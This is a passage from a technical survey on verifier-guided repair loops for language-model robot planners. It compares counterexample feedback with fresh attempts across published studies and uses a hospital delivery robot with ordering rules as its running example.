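A checker that has searched backwards from successful deliveries can provide a better list, showing that after step 2 "go to hall" keeps the delivery possible and "go to laundry" does not. Including that line in the message leaves the model little to work out, but it also means the checker has done most of the repair.

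### Corrective re-prompting

Raman and colleagues' 2022 method, corrective re-prompting, returned precondition errors to the model. *CAPE*, by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, developed the method further and tested error messages with different amounts of detail. One language model writes the next step in ordinary English, and a second matches it to the robot's most similar action. If that action's preconditions do not hold, software adds an error message to the unfinished plan, followed by "A correct step would be to:", and the first model completes the sentence.

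The error has three forms. The shortest is "Task Failed". A longer one names the action and the object the robot could not use, and the longest also gives the unmet precondition. For example, a plan for tidying a pantry has the robot put away cereal it has not picked up. The error is that the robot is not holding the cereal, and the model replies with "Grab cereal". The model never receives a list of the robot's skills or their preconditions, so it has to infer them from these errors and the steps so far.

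A correction can also fail. In a trial with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, the plan had the robot pick up an energy drink while it was still holding a cap. After the error, the model proposed putting the cap on the door. This caused a second error because the robot was not near the door, so the model proposed walking there first.

In VirtualHome, a household simulator, Raman and colleagues tested 100 tasks in seven scenes. Without feedback, the robot could carry out 72.5% of plans in full, and re-prompting raised this to between 96% and 99%. Human annotators judged 38.2% of plans correct without feedback and 49.6% with the best version of CAPE. On Spot, with six tasks in two scenes, that version raised the share of executable plans from 41.6% to 100% and the share of correct plans from 16.7% to 50%. The most detailed form of error message worked best in both settings, though its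 advantage in VirtualHome was small.

The gap between the two measures exists because a robot can carry out every step of a plan that does the wrong thing. That remains true with newer models, though these tests used OpenAI's davinci-instruct models, which are long out of date. Precondition errors are also easier to repair than violations of rules about order. If the robot is not holding the cereal, it can pick the cereal up immediately before the failed step. The only way to repair a violation of rule 1 is to choose a different route earlier in the plan.

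### The Safety Chip

Yang and colleagues' system, the Safety Chip, applies re-prompting to rules about order. It first translates each English rule into LTL. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, and software matches each phrase to a database entry by comparing numerical representations of their meanings. The model then translates a version of the sentence with letters in place of names, and software puts the names back.

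For example, "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes "Don't pick up A before putting B in C", and then ¬grabbed(A) U in(B, C). An expert should question this formula because U requires the robot to put the fish away even if it never touches the pie. The sample translations that the system gives the language model use W for similar sentences.

Software joins the formulas with "and" and builds a single automaton from them. The system uses this automaton to block the planner's unsafe actions. If the system only blocked an action, the planner's prompt would stay the same, and the planner would likely propose that action again. The system therefore prompts a language model to explain the violation, giving it the rules in English, the valid actions so far, the blocked action, and the truth values before and after each action. The planner receives the explanation as an error message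 and proposes another action.

The language model that writes the explanation plays no part in checking whether the action is safe. If it gives the wrong reason, it may mislead the planner and waste a round, but the automaton will still block the next unsafe action.

In one example, the robot has to reach a toilet. It must enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The planner isn't given either rule and first proposes walking to the bathroom. The error message contains only the living-room rule, so the planner proposes the living room next. The system blocks that too, and the second error message contains the bedroom rule. If the first message had included both rules, the planner could have found the right order after one rejection.

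Yang and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome on 20 household tasks, with one to five rules per task. In the "four rooms" tests, the rules covered only the order and number of room visits. The "household objects" tests added rules about opening, holding and placing things. A run was safe if the robot never broke a rule, and successful if it reached the goal.

| System | Four rooms: success | Four rooms: safety | Household objects: success | Household objects: safety |
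|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rate follows from the design, since the automaton blocked every violation and the simulator supplied the truth values. The 98% success rate is more informative, because a system that blocked every action would also be perfectly safe. However, each prompt contained a worked example with the correct actions for the same task, so the planner only had to adapt a known solution to the rules.

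Without expert checking, the system sometimes enforced a mistranslated rule. Safety and success both fell because the system then blocked harmless actions and allowed ones that broke the intended rule.

Yang and colleagues then tried the system on a Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. The robot ran two tasks twice each, with up to ten rules per task. The Safety Chip had a success rate of 98% and a safety rate of 100%. With the rules only in the prompt, success was also 98%, but safety was 34%. Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program for the robot, had 53% success and 55% safety.

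Safety dropped sharply when there were more rules. The planner that had the rules only in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, and in none with more than five. For Code as Policies, the share of safe runs fell from 70% to 40%.

All the language-model calls in the simulator tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the low scores from putting rules in the prompt are weak evidence about current models.

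### Feedback on new robot skills

INPROVF, a system by Meng and colleagues, prompts a language model for new robot skills instead of a new plan, so its prompt has to describe a controller that reacts to its surroundings. Before any repair, a language model describes in English what each proposition means physically and how the existing controller behaves. The repair prompt combines these descriptions with the robot's skills, the task specification, and the event that broke one of the controller's assumptions.

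If the proposed skills fail the check, the system sends one of three kinds of feedback:

- Syntax: the model has written a skill incorrectly. For example, a skill's precondition may include something that the robot cannot control.
- Safety: a skill breaks a constraint, for example by taking the robot into an area where a cone is standing.
- Liveness: the robot cannot keep reaching one of its goals, such as returning an empty cup to the loading table.

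Software derives the safety and liveness feedback from the counterstrategy, the environment's way of defeating the robot. For safety, it looks for states where the robot has no valid move and identifies the constraint the robot broke on the way there. For liveness, it looks for a group of states the robot cannot leave and lists the goals the robot pursues there without reaching them. The model receives this feedback in a sentence or two instead of the whole counterstrategy, which may be a large automaton.

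Meng and colleagues tested 12 unexpected events in four workspaces, with three runs per event and at most five rounds of feedback. Using OpenAI's o1-preview, the system found a working repair in 35 of 36 runs. It succeeded in 26 runs without the feedback and in 20 without the English descriptions. The descriptions may matter as much as the feedback, although 12 events are too few to settle this. Meng and colleagues measured whether the final skills passed the check, but not whether the descriptions were accurate.

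### Counterexamples in a few sentences

If a plan can unfold in many ways, a full counterexample may be too large for a short message. In 2018, Feng and colleagues addressed this for warehouse robots with sentences of the form "The robot does X when Y is true". The set of sentences must be as small as possible, every sentence must describe what the robot does in at least one state of the counterexample (soundness), and exactly one sentence must cover each state (completeness).

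Their method chooses the counterexample and the sentences together, by solving an optimisation problem. Let λ be the highest acceptable probability of reaching a bad state, and let p(s) stand for the probability of reaching one from state s within the counterexample. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The solver minimises the number of sentences under these conditions:

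- p(start) > λ, so the counterexample proves a violation.
- p(s) = 1 if s is a bad state.
- In any other state, p(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · p(s′), where a is the action chosen in s and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. If no action is chosen, p(s) = 0.
- At least one selected sentence describes each chosen action.

Software then follows the counterexample from its starting state and lists each sentence when it first applies.

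On maps from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells, the counterexamples had 9 to 99 states, and three sentences were always enough to describe each one. The longest calculation took 32 seconds. An older method that minimises the number of states ran out of time after an hour on the three largest maps. On the 20 × 20 map, though, it found a counterexample with 19 states, while the one with the fewest sentences had 39. A shorter explanation can therefore cover a larger and less specific set of behaviours.

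Feng and colleagues intended the sentences for human readers and did not test whether people or language models could use them to repair a plan. Plan A's counterexample has only five positions, so it does not need such compression.

### Explanations that misstate the trace

A language model's explanation can make a trace easier to read, but it can also be wrong. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, measured this for computer hardware. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain eight counterexamples and compared its answers with explanations they wrote beforehand. An answer counted as faithful only if it gave the right moment of failure, signal and type of fault, and contained no invented signals.

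With the first prompt, only three of the eight answers were faithful. The model always named the right signal and never invented one, but it got the moment of failure right only four times. In longer traces, it sometimes chose the point where the signals first went wrong instead of the point where the rule failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then put the failing step in the prompt and described the types of fault more clearly. These changes were enough for six cases, and the other two needed hints written for them. Because the prompt was revised and tested on the same eight cases, it may do less well on new ones.

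For plan A, the corresponding mistake would be to report that "go to laundry" broke rule 1. That step didn't break the rule, although changing it happens to be the right repair. A message can instead state the step's actual role: "Since step 3, the robot has needed to sanitise before entering the ward." Software can write this sentence without a language model, because the monitor for rule 1 moves from Clear to Pending at position 3.

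Another option is to test the explanation before sending it. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) does this by reconstructing the checker's evidence from the explanation alone. A program compares the reconstruction with the original, and any fact that appears only in the reconstruction suggests an error in the explanation. On 420 pieces of evidence from financial compliance checks, explanations from a small model trained for the task passed 90.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models. Some of the failures were false alarms, because the reconstruction itself can be wrong.

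Rodriguez and colleagues note that templates are faithful by construction but that someone has to write one for each new kind of evidence. The delivery robot has only three formulas and four actions, so a person can write and check every template in an afternoon.

### Suggested fixes that break another rule

A message can describe the violation correctly and still suggest a bad repair, such as "sanitise before entering the ward" for plan A.

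Requests for small changes make this more likely. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model writes a planning problem in a formal language, and software turns errors into instructions for specific, minimal edits. This works well when the problem is missing a single fact, such as a connection between two places. But an instruction to correct step 4 of plan A with minimal changes steers the model towards "sanitise" and away from the route it chose at step 3.

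Before sending a suggestion to the model, the software can test it by editing the plan and running the full check. With "sanitise" added before step 4, plan A fails rule 2, so that suggestion should not go into the message. If an edited plan passes, the system can use it without asking the model for another attempt.

### Too much history

Each round adds a failed plan and its counterexample to the prompt, which can make the relevant facts harder to find. When the Safety Chip had ten rules to enforce, its request for an explanation listed whether each of twelve propositions was true before and after each movement, though often only one had changed.

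Wu and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call cognitive overload. With all the safety rules in the prompt, a planner that reasoned step by step completed 67.0% of tasks, up from 59.1% without the rules, and one that answered directly completed 70.5%, up from 56.8%. Since the rules helped both planners, the comparison suggests that the step-by-step planner made less use of them, not that a long list does harm.

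Designers can still safely cut much of the message by listing only the propositions that changed at each step and reducing each earlier failure to one line with the plan, the flagged step and the broken rule. The message should keep the event that triggered the rule, however far back it was.

Removing propositions that do not appear in the broken rule is riskier. Rule 1 mentions only the laundry, the ward and sanitising, so a filter based on that rule would delete "carrying" from plan A's trace. The model would then have no sign that sanitising in the laundry breaks rule 2. A safer filter keeps every proposition in the specification.

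## Explained feedback compared with a fresh attempt

A loop that returns counterexamples gives the language model both information about its last plan and another try, and the extra try may be enough by itself. Suppose a model sends the delivery robot through the hall in half of its plans and through the laundry in the rest, and only one route passes the check. If the model writes four plans independently and a sound checker tests them all, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A loop with four rounds could therefore succeed about 94% of the time even if the counterexamples had no effect.

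A designer who wants to know whether counterexamples help should compare the re-prompting loop with a series of fresh attempts. Each fresh attempt is a new sample from the original prompt, with no mention of earlier failures.

### A fair test

Feedback can appear to help when compared with a model's first attempt, but not when compared with fresh attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries for each. The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. When each retry included the failed program and its test results, it solved 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points over the first attempt. With eight fresh attempts instead, it solved 74.9%.

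A fair test keeps the model, checker and budget the same and varies only the model's input after a failure. For plan A, which breaks rule 1 by going through the laundry, the test could have four conditions.

| Condition | What the model reads after plan A fails | What a difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The original prompt | – |
| Bare rejection | The prompt, plan A and a notice that it failed | The effect of seeing the failed plan |
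| Wrong counterexample | The same, plus the evidence against some other plan | The effect of a longer, more technical message |
| Correct counterexample | The same, plus the evidence against plan A | The value of the information itself |

Few experiments include all four. The wrong counterexample serves as a placebo. If it helps as much as the correct one, the model is not using the counterexample's content.

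Repair and fresh attempts can be compared at an equal number of calls or an equal number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Comparing them at equal calls favours repair, because a repair prompt that includes its history grows with every round, so repair uses more tokens for the same number of calls. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) report an experiment on mathematical proofs in which a repair attempt used about 9,100 input tokens on average and a fresh attempt used 115.

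Fresh attempts also need some randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model chooses its most likely output, so repeating the prompt returns much the same plan every time. Verma noticed this before running the experiment and raised the temperature to 0.8 for all retries.

### GPT-4 with a sound checker

Much of the scepticism about feedback goes back to Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati's *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested GPT-4 on four types of problem, with 100 examples of each. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it writes a plan for restacking blocks by hand. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic but uses meaningless names. For example, an action might be called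 "succumb" and require a fact called "pain".

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds with a sound checker. Each repair prompt contained every earlier answer and the feedback on it. The feedback was a bare rejection, the first error, or all the errors. In the planning problems, an error was an action whose preconditions did not hold or a goal that the plan did not reach.

| Problem type | One attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
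|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Fifteen fresh attempts use the same number of model calls as the loop. Stechly and colleagues added the column for 25 attempts because fresh prompts are much cheaper. They concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the feedback's content mattered much less than earlier work had claimed.

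Three of the four rows support them. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the differences between the types of feedback are small enough to be due to chance. In Game of 24, the re-prompting loop beat 15 fresh attempts, but naming the error scored only two points higher than telling the model only that its answer was wrong.

Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the prompt included the first error, compared with 68% with 15 fresh attempts and 72% with 25. Of the 60 or so problems that one attempt left unsolved, feedback solved about 47 and 15 fresh attempts about 28. The loop with bare rejections reached only 60%, so the gain must have come from the content of the error message. This exception matters because Blocksworld is the closest of the four to the hospital delivery, with a short list of actions, explicit preconditions and everyday names.

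The evidence for the sound checker is stronger. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its score on graph colouring fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It also accepted 64 of 345 faulty Blocksworld plans, which a robot would have tried to carry out.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found much the same for Python programs. In their loop, a model reads a failed program and its error message, explains the fault in words, and writes a new version. When both methods generated the same number of programs, repair was often no better than fresh attempts, and its results depended on the split between first drafts and repairs. GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts when it wrote ten first drafts and repaired each once, but 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts when it wrote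 two drafts and repaired each ten times.

Weak explanations seem to have limited repair. When human programmers wrote them in place of GPT-4, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. A model checker's counterexample does not depend on the language model's diagnosis, so these results may understate how much counterexamples can help.

### Tests in which the content mattered

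Several experiments from 2026 found that the content of feedback had a large effect. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state. After a wrong answer, it had up to five more tries.

| Feedback | Correct at first attempt | Correct at the end | Wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
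| None | 49.2% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| Violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| Violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% | 97.1% |

The first row is a poor substitute for fresh attempts because the model ran at temperature zero and had little chance of producing a different answer. The last two rows are easier to compare because the model receives new information in both, and they differ only in the counterexample.

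However, this kind of counterexample is unusually helpful because it shows permitted behaviour. The solver looks for a state that satisfies all the requirements but contradicts the model's answer. If the answer leaves an alarm off when it is required to be on, the counterexample shows the alarm on. Plan A's counterexample shows only a forbidden run, so the model still has to find a permitted one.

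A counterexample can also supply details of the task that the prompt left out. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to write regular expressions (patterns for matching text) from brief descriptions. The model had up to four attempts at each of 30 tasks. It solved 27 when given strings that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected, 8 when told only to correct itself, and 7 when given only the number of failed tests.

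The descriptions were often vague, for example "Letter preceded by a number", and a hidden pattern determined the right answers, so the failing strings showed the model what the description meant. A delivery robot's model similarly lacks information it needs if its original prompt omits rules 1 and 2. Fresh attempts can then succeed only by luck, whereas a counterexample reveals something about a rule the model could not have known. If the designer already has both rules in English, adding them to the original prompt would remove some of the advantage of feedback.

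In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) used 50 small text adventure games, generated with TextWorld, to study the parts of the message separately. Each model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game returned an error if a command was impossible. Each model had four calls per game.

| Feedback after an impossible command | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
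|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus allowed commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Telling the model where the plan failed helped little, and the format hardly mattered. Almost all of the gain came from the list of up to 12 allowed commands. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included taking a spork from that chest, the move it needed to win. With the original error message, raising the limit from four calls to eight won no extra games on a subset of 15.

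Ray and Goyal did not include fresh attempts, so their results show which feedback is best but not whether repair is worth doing. Such a list would also help less with plan A, whose mistake comes before the flagged step.

### Rule lists with and without feedback

Arya and colleagues compared feedback with restarts. Their rule lists apply to whole families of grid maps, in which a robot must visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a list for three small training maps. After each PRISM check, the model received feedback and wrote a complete revised list, for up to seven rounds. On random grids, the system ran eight separate loops for each set of training maps.

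The feedback covers up to three failing requirements, starting with those that miss their thresholds by the most. For each, it gives the two states where runs are most likely to step into certain failure, the rule that applied there, and the immediate risk of every possible move. It never includes the best move, because the model might then write a rule for that one situation instead of a general one. The prompt also contains the loop's earlier rule lists and their results.

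After all the loops finish, a conventional program tries small edits to the best lists, such as dropping a rule, adding a condition or swapping two neighbouring rules. It keeps an edit if the list moves closer to meeting its requirements overall. This step does not call the language model.

Arya and colleagues then checked the final lists on new maps, most of them larger than the training maps. Coverage is the share of these maps on which PRISM verified the list.

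| Method | Coverage, random grids | Model calls | Coverage, patterned maps | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and edits | 91.3% | 55.8 | 89.4% | 36.4 |
| Restarts in place of feedback | 77.0% | 56.0 | 75.0% | 42.0 |
| Feedback without edits | 85.7% | 55.8 | 71.8% | 36.4 |
| One model-written list | 76.2% | 1.0 | 43.1% | 1.0 |

On random grids, the full method beat restarts by 14.3 points with the same number of calls, a statistically significant difference. Restarts used more than 50 extra calls but scored less than one point higher than a single list. Without the edit step, feedback still beat restarts by 8.7 points. The restart condition replaced only the feedback, so it presumably still included the edit step, which makes the 8.7-point lead more impressive.

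The results on the patterned maps are less clear. Without edits, feedback did slightly worse than restarts, but coverage varied too much between runs to establish which method is better. Feedback also made no difference on a model of a Mars rover's resource manager, where both methods reached 100%. Arya and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls but not the same number of tokens, so the restarts probably used fewer tokens.

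### The cost of showing the failed plan

Every repair prompt in these loops contains the failed answer, which can do harm. Li and Li tested this with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They gave each model four more tries, under each condition, at hard problems it had already failed. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialised in proofs.

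| What the prompt adds to the problem and instruction | Solved by Qwen, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and its own error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and error, without the proof | 41 | 30 |

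Adding the failed proof to the prompt roughly halved the number of problems each model solved. For Qwen, adding the correct error message recovered most of the loss. It worked better than a similar message from another problem, so Qwen was using the content. Repair still did no better than a fresh attempt. Much of Qwen's recovery came from messages about using an obsolete version of Lean, a narrow kind of mistake. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the messages.

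One likely reason for the harm is copying. When the prompt included the model's own failed proof, Qwen returned an exact copy in 16.6% of tries and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of a different theorem, copying almost vanished and the scores recovered, so the extra length did not cause the harm. Verma found that models also copy code. They wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries when the prompt contained the failed one, and in 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

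Fresh attempts also succeeded more often than repair in longer runs. On a separate set of 11 problems, Li and Li allowed up to 64 attempts with a growing history. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of repair runs and an estimated 75.3% of runs with fresh attempts. Qwen's figures were 44.5% and 62.8%, but with so few problems, that gap could be due to chance. Repair looked worse when the comparison counted total tokens instead of attempts.

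A planner that copies plan A with small changes will probably keep the laundry route. A designer can try a prompt that states the violated rule and leaves out the old plan. In Li and Li's test, a similar prompt that included only the error message avoided most of the harm, but it didn't beat a fresh attempt either.

### Why the results disagree

Model strength explains part of the pattern. Across six combinations of model and numerical precision, Verma found that the better a model was at first attempts, the less it lost by seeing its failed program, from 13.8 points for the weakest to 1.9 for the strongest. A strong model's failed attempt is usually closer to a correct one, so staying near it does less harm. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four coding models and did worse only for the smallest. However, temperature also differed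 in that comparison, at zero for repair and 0.8 for fresh attempts.

In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide when models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate over 15 repair rounds in the language Dafny, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving. For the open models, repair did no better than fresh attempts using the same amount of compute. Gemini's gains show that a strong model can keep improving with feedback, but they do not by themselves show that fresh attempts would have done worse.

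A model's strength cannot fully explain whether feedback helps it. GPT-4 gained from error messages in Blocksworld but not in graph colouring, and the two small models in TextWorld gained more than 40 points.

How far the message narrows the choice explains more of the results. "Points 1 and 3 are both red" rules out some colourings but leaves many others, and changing one colour may create a new clash. In Blocksworld, an unmet precondition often implies the missing action, such as putting the block down if the hand is full. The TextWorld lists and the dialysis counterexamples sometimes contained the answer. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a study of planning for machines with several components, also supports this explanation. Its full method succeeded in 87.9% of tasks with GPT-5. A version that sent simpler messages to the same stages had the second-lowest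 success rate of the four the study compared.

Arya and colleagues also point out that their checker returns probabilities, whereas the earlier studies used yes-or-no verdicts. If one rule list misses its threshold by a wide margin and the next only just misses it, the probabilities show that the change helped, while two plain rejections would look the same. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the same messages without the numbers, and the messages also identified the faulty rule and the risk of each move. Graded verdicts are not necessary, since Blocksworld, TextWorld and the dialysis questions all showed large gains without them.

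Familiar names also matter, at least for older models. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld differ only in their names, yet error messages helped GPT-4 a great deal in the first and not at all in the second. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on both versions with up to five rounds of feedback. GPT-4o's score rose from 35.5% to 69.5% on Blocksworld, but only from 0% to 3.8% on Mystery Blocksworld. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rose from 43.3% to 65.5% on Mystery Blocksworld. The study didn't compare feedback with fresh attempts, so some of that rise may come from the extra tries. Still, the result suggests that unfamiliar names hinder stronger models less. The difficulty that unfamiliar names cause for older models is another reason to use everyday phrases instead of variable names in the repair prompt.

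### Choosing between repair and a fresh attempt

After a plan fails the check, the designer has to choose between asking the model for a repair and asking for a fresh attempt. Let r be the chance that a repair passes the check and p the chance that a fresh attempt does, and let c_r and c_f be the tokens or time each uses. Repair is the better next call if r / c_r is greater than p / c_f. The designer should estimate both chances from tasks on which the first plan failed. These tasks are harder than average, so using the model's overall pass rate for p would overestimate a fresh attempt's chance of passing.

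Suppose a repair passes 40% of the time and uses 2,000 tokens, while a fresh attempt passes 15% of the time and uses 500. The fresh attempt is better per token, with 0.3 expected passes per thousand tokens against 0.2 for the repair. But repair is better if the number of calls is limited because someone is waiting for the robot.

A designer can estimate these figures by running both methods on a few dozen recorded failures. Without such data, repair is probably the better choice when the message includes a rule missing from the original prompt or a short list of moves that keep the goal possible. A fresh attempt is better when the checker can return only a rejection, the model is weak, or its plans vary enough that another sample may well pass.

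A system can also combine explained feedback with fresh attempts. Arya and colleagues' system does this, because each of its loops starts from a fresh list and stops after a few rounds. Olausson and colleagues' results favour many first drafts with one repair each. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* describes a more adaptive method, REx, which uses Thompson sampling to choose between repair and a fresh sample. In general, Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each option's chance of success, draws a random value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest value. It therefore chooses an option less often if that option keeps failing.

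For the delivery robot, a simpler scheme should be enough. The original prompt contains both rules, and the model writes three plans at once. If none passes, the system sends a repair prompt for one of them, with the counterexample and the moves that keep the delivery possible. If the new plan breaks the same rule at the same step, the model is probably copying the failed plan, so the system discards that history and starts again from the original prompt.

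## How often the loop succeeds and how many rounds to allow

A sound checker can reject bad plans but doesn't guarantee that the language model will produce a good one. The right number of rounds to allow depends on how often later rounds succeed after earlier ones have failed.

### Why the loop may never finish

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis always finishes if the number of candidates is finite. Its generator can propose only candidates that are correct on every counterexample found so far, so each new counterexample rules out at least the candidate that produced it. Eventually the generator either proposes a correct candidate or runs out of candidates, and running out proves that no correct candidate exists.

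The hospital delivery robot has eight commands: five that each send it to a different place, plus pick up, sanitise and hand over. These give 37,448 plans of one to five commands. Plan A's counterexample rules out nine of them: plan A's first four commands alone, and the eight plans that add one more command to those four. A generator that never produced a plan ruled out by an earlier counterexample would eventually have to produce a valid one, because the 37,448 include plan D, which is valid.

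A language model reads the counterexample as text, and nothing forces it to avoid the plan that failed, so it may return the same plan in the next round. Xu and colleagues saw models repeat the same mistake until the budget ran out, for example by moving a block before clearing the one on top of it. Models can also alternate between answers. *As You Wish* reports that this could happen when either the mission-writing or the formula-writing model was allowed to change its answer after a disagreement, so the system now assigns the fault to one model at a time.

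Software can at least detect repetition. *GAVEL* (2026), a task planner, makes simple repairs, such as adding a "navigate" step when an object is out of reach, without calling the language model. It records every plan it has considered and stops editing when an edit leads back to one of them. It also keeps the best plan so far, because an edit can make a plan worse. The record can't make the language model produce a new plan, so GAVEL also limits the number of model calls.

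### A simple formula and why it misleads

Suppose that each round produces a valid plan with the same probability p, whatever happened before. All of the first B rounds fail with probability (1 − p)^B, so the loop succeeds within B rounds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. On average, it needs 1/p rounds.

This formula overestimates success when p varies between tasks. Suppose p is 0.6 for 80% of deliveries and 0 for the other 20%, perhaps because a locked door leaves no acceptable route or because the model always makes the same mistake. The first round then succeeds on 48% of deliveries, but a designer who assumes p is 0.48 for every delivery will greatly overestimate the benefit of extra rounds.

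| Rounds allowed | Actual success | Prediction with p = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 85.9% |
| 5 | 79.2% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 99.9% |

With ten rounds, the designer expects about one failure in 700 deliveries and gets one in five.

The pass rate can fall from round to round even if the model's chance of solving each solvable delivery stays the same. Suppose 80% of deliveries are solvable, and each of these has a 60% chance of passing in any round. Then 48% of all deliveries pass in round one. Of those still unsolved, 37% pass in round two, 23% in round three and 12% in round four, because solvable deliveries leave the pool as they pass and the impossible ones remain. A falling rate can also mean that the growing history is confusing the model. In either case, measuring the pass rate in each round can reveal that further rounds will help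 less than the first one suggests.

Ray and Goyal found a similar flattening when they varied the number of calls on 15 text games. With detailed feedback, the larger of their two models won 8 games with two calls, 11 with four, 11 with six and 12 with eight. The smaller model won 5, 9, 11 and 11 with the same numbers of calls.

### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for deciding how many tries to allow in a loop between a language model and a program verifier. It assumes four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop in the program repeats), and passing a final check by a logic solver. It also assumes that each try at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and that after a failure the model tries the same stage again.

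Let T be the average number of tries needed to pass one stage. The first try always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and leaves the process where it started, so T = 1 + (1 − δ)T, which gives T = 1/δ. Four stages take 4/δ tries on average, or eight if δ is 0.5.

This is an average, although the title calls it a bound, and many runs take longer. If δ is 0.5, a run has a 36% chance of needing more than eight tries, because that happens whenever fewer than four of the first eight succeed. The paper also gives an upper limit on the chance of needing more than k tries, a constant multiplied by (1 − δ)^k. With the constant from its proof, this limit is at most 3% in the same case, well below the actual 36%, so it can't be right. The limit shrinks too fast as k grows because it describes waiting for one success instead of four. A timeout set from this limit would cut off many more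 runs than expected.

At one point the paper also gives 4/δ − 3 as the exact average. That would be correct if a single try could pass several stages, because there would then be an average of 4/δ − 4 failed tries followed by one that succeeds.

The paper reports more than 90,000 trials, all of them simulations of the assumed process with no language model involved. For each of nine values of δ, a program repeatedly drew four random waiting times and added them. The averages closely matched 4/δ, as expected mathematically. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

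The assumptions also fit robot plans poorly. A plan check has only one stage, so the formula reduces to 1/p. The assumed process never moves backwards, but adding "sanitise" to plan A satisfies rule 1 and breaks rule 2. The loop is guaranteed to finish only if δ is above zero for every task, which isn't true if some tasks have no acceptable plan.

### Success over three rounds

The most detailed measurements of success rates come from Xu and colleagues' tests of SafeInferCom. They used 500 tasks, 100 from each of five standard planning problems, such as restacking blocks, delivering packages and running a lift. The language models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which reason at length before they write a plan. A conventional validator checked mostly preconditions and goals, so these tasks had no ordering rules like rule 1.

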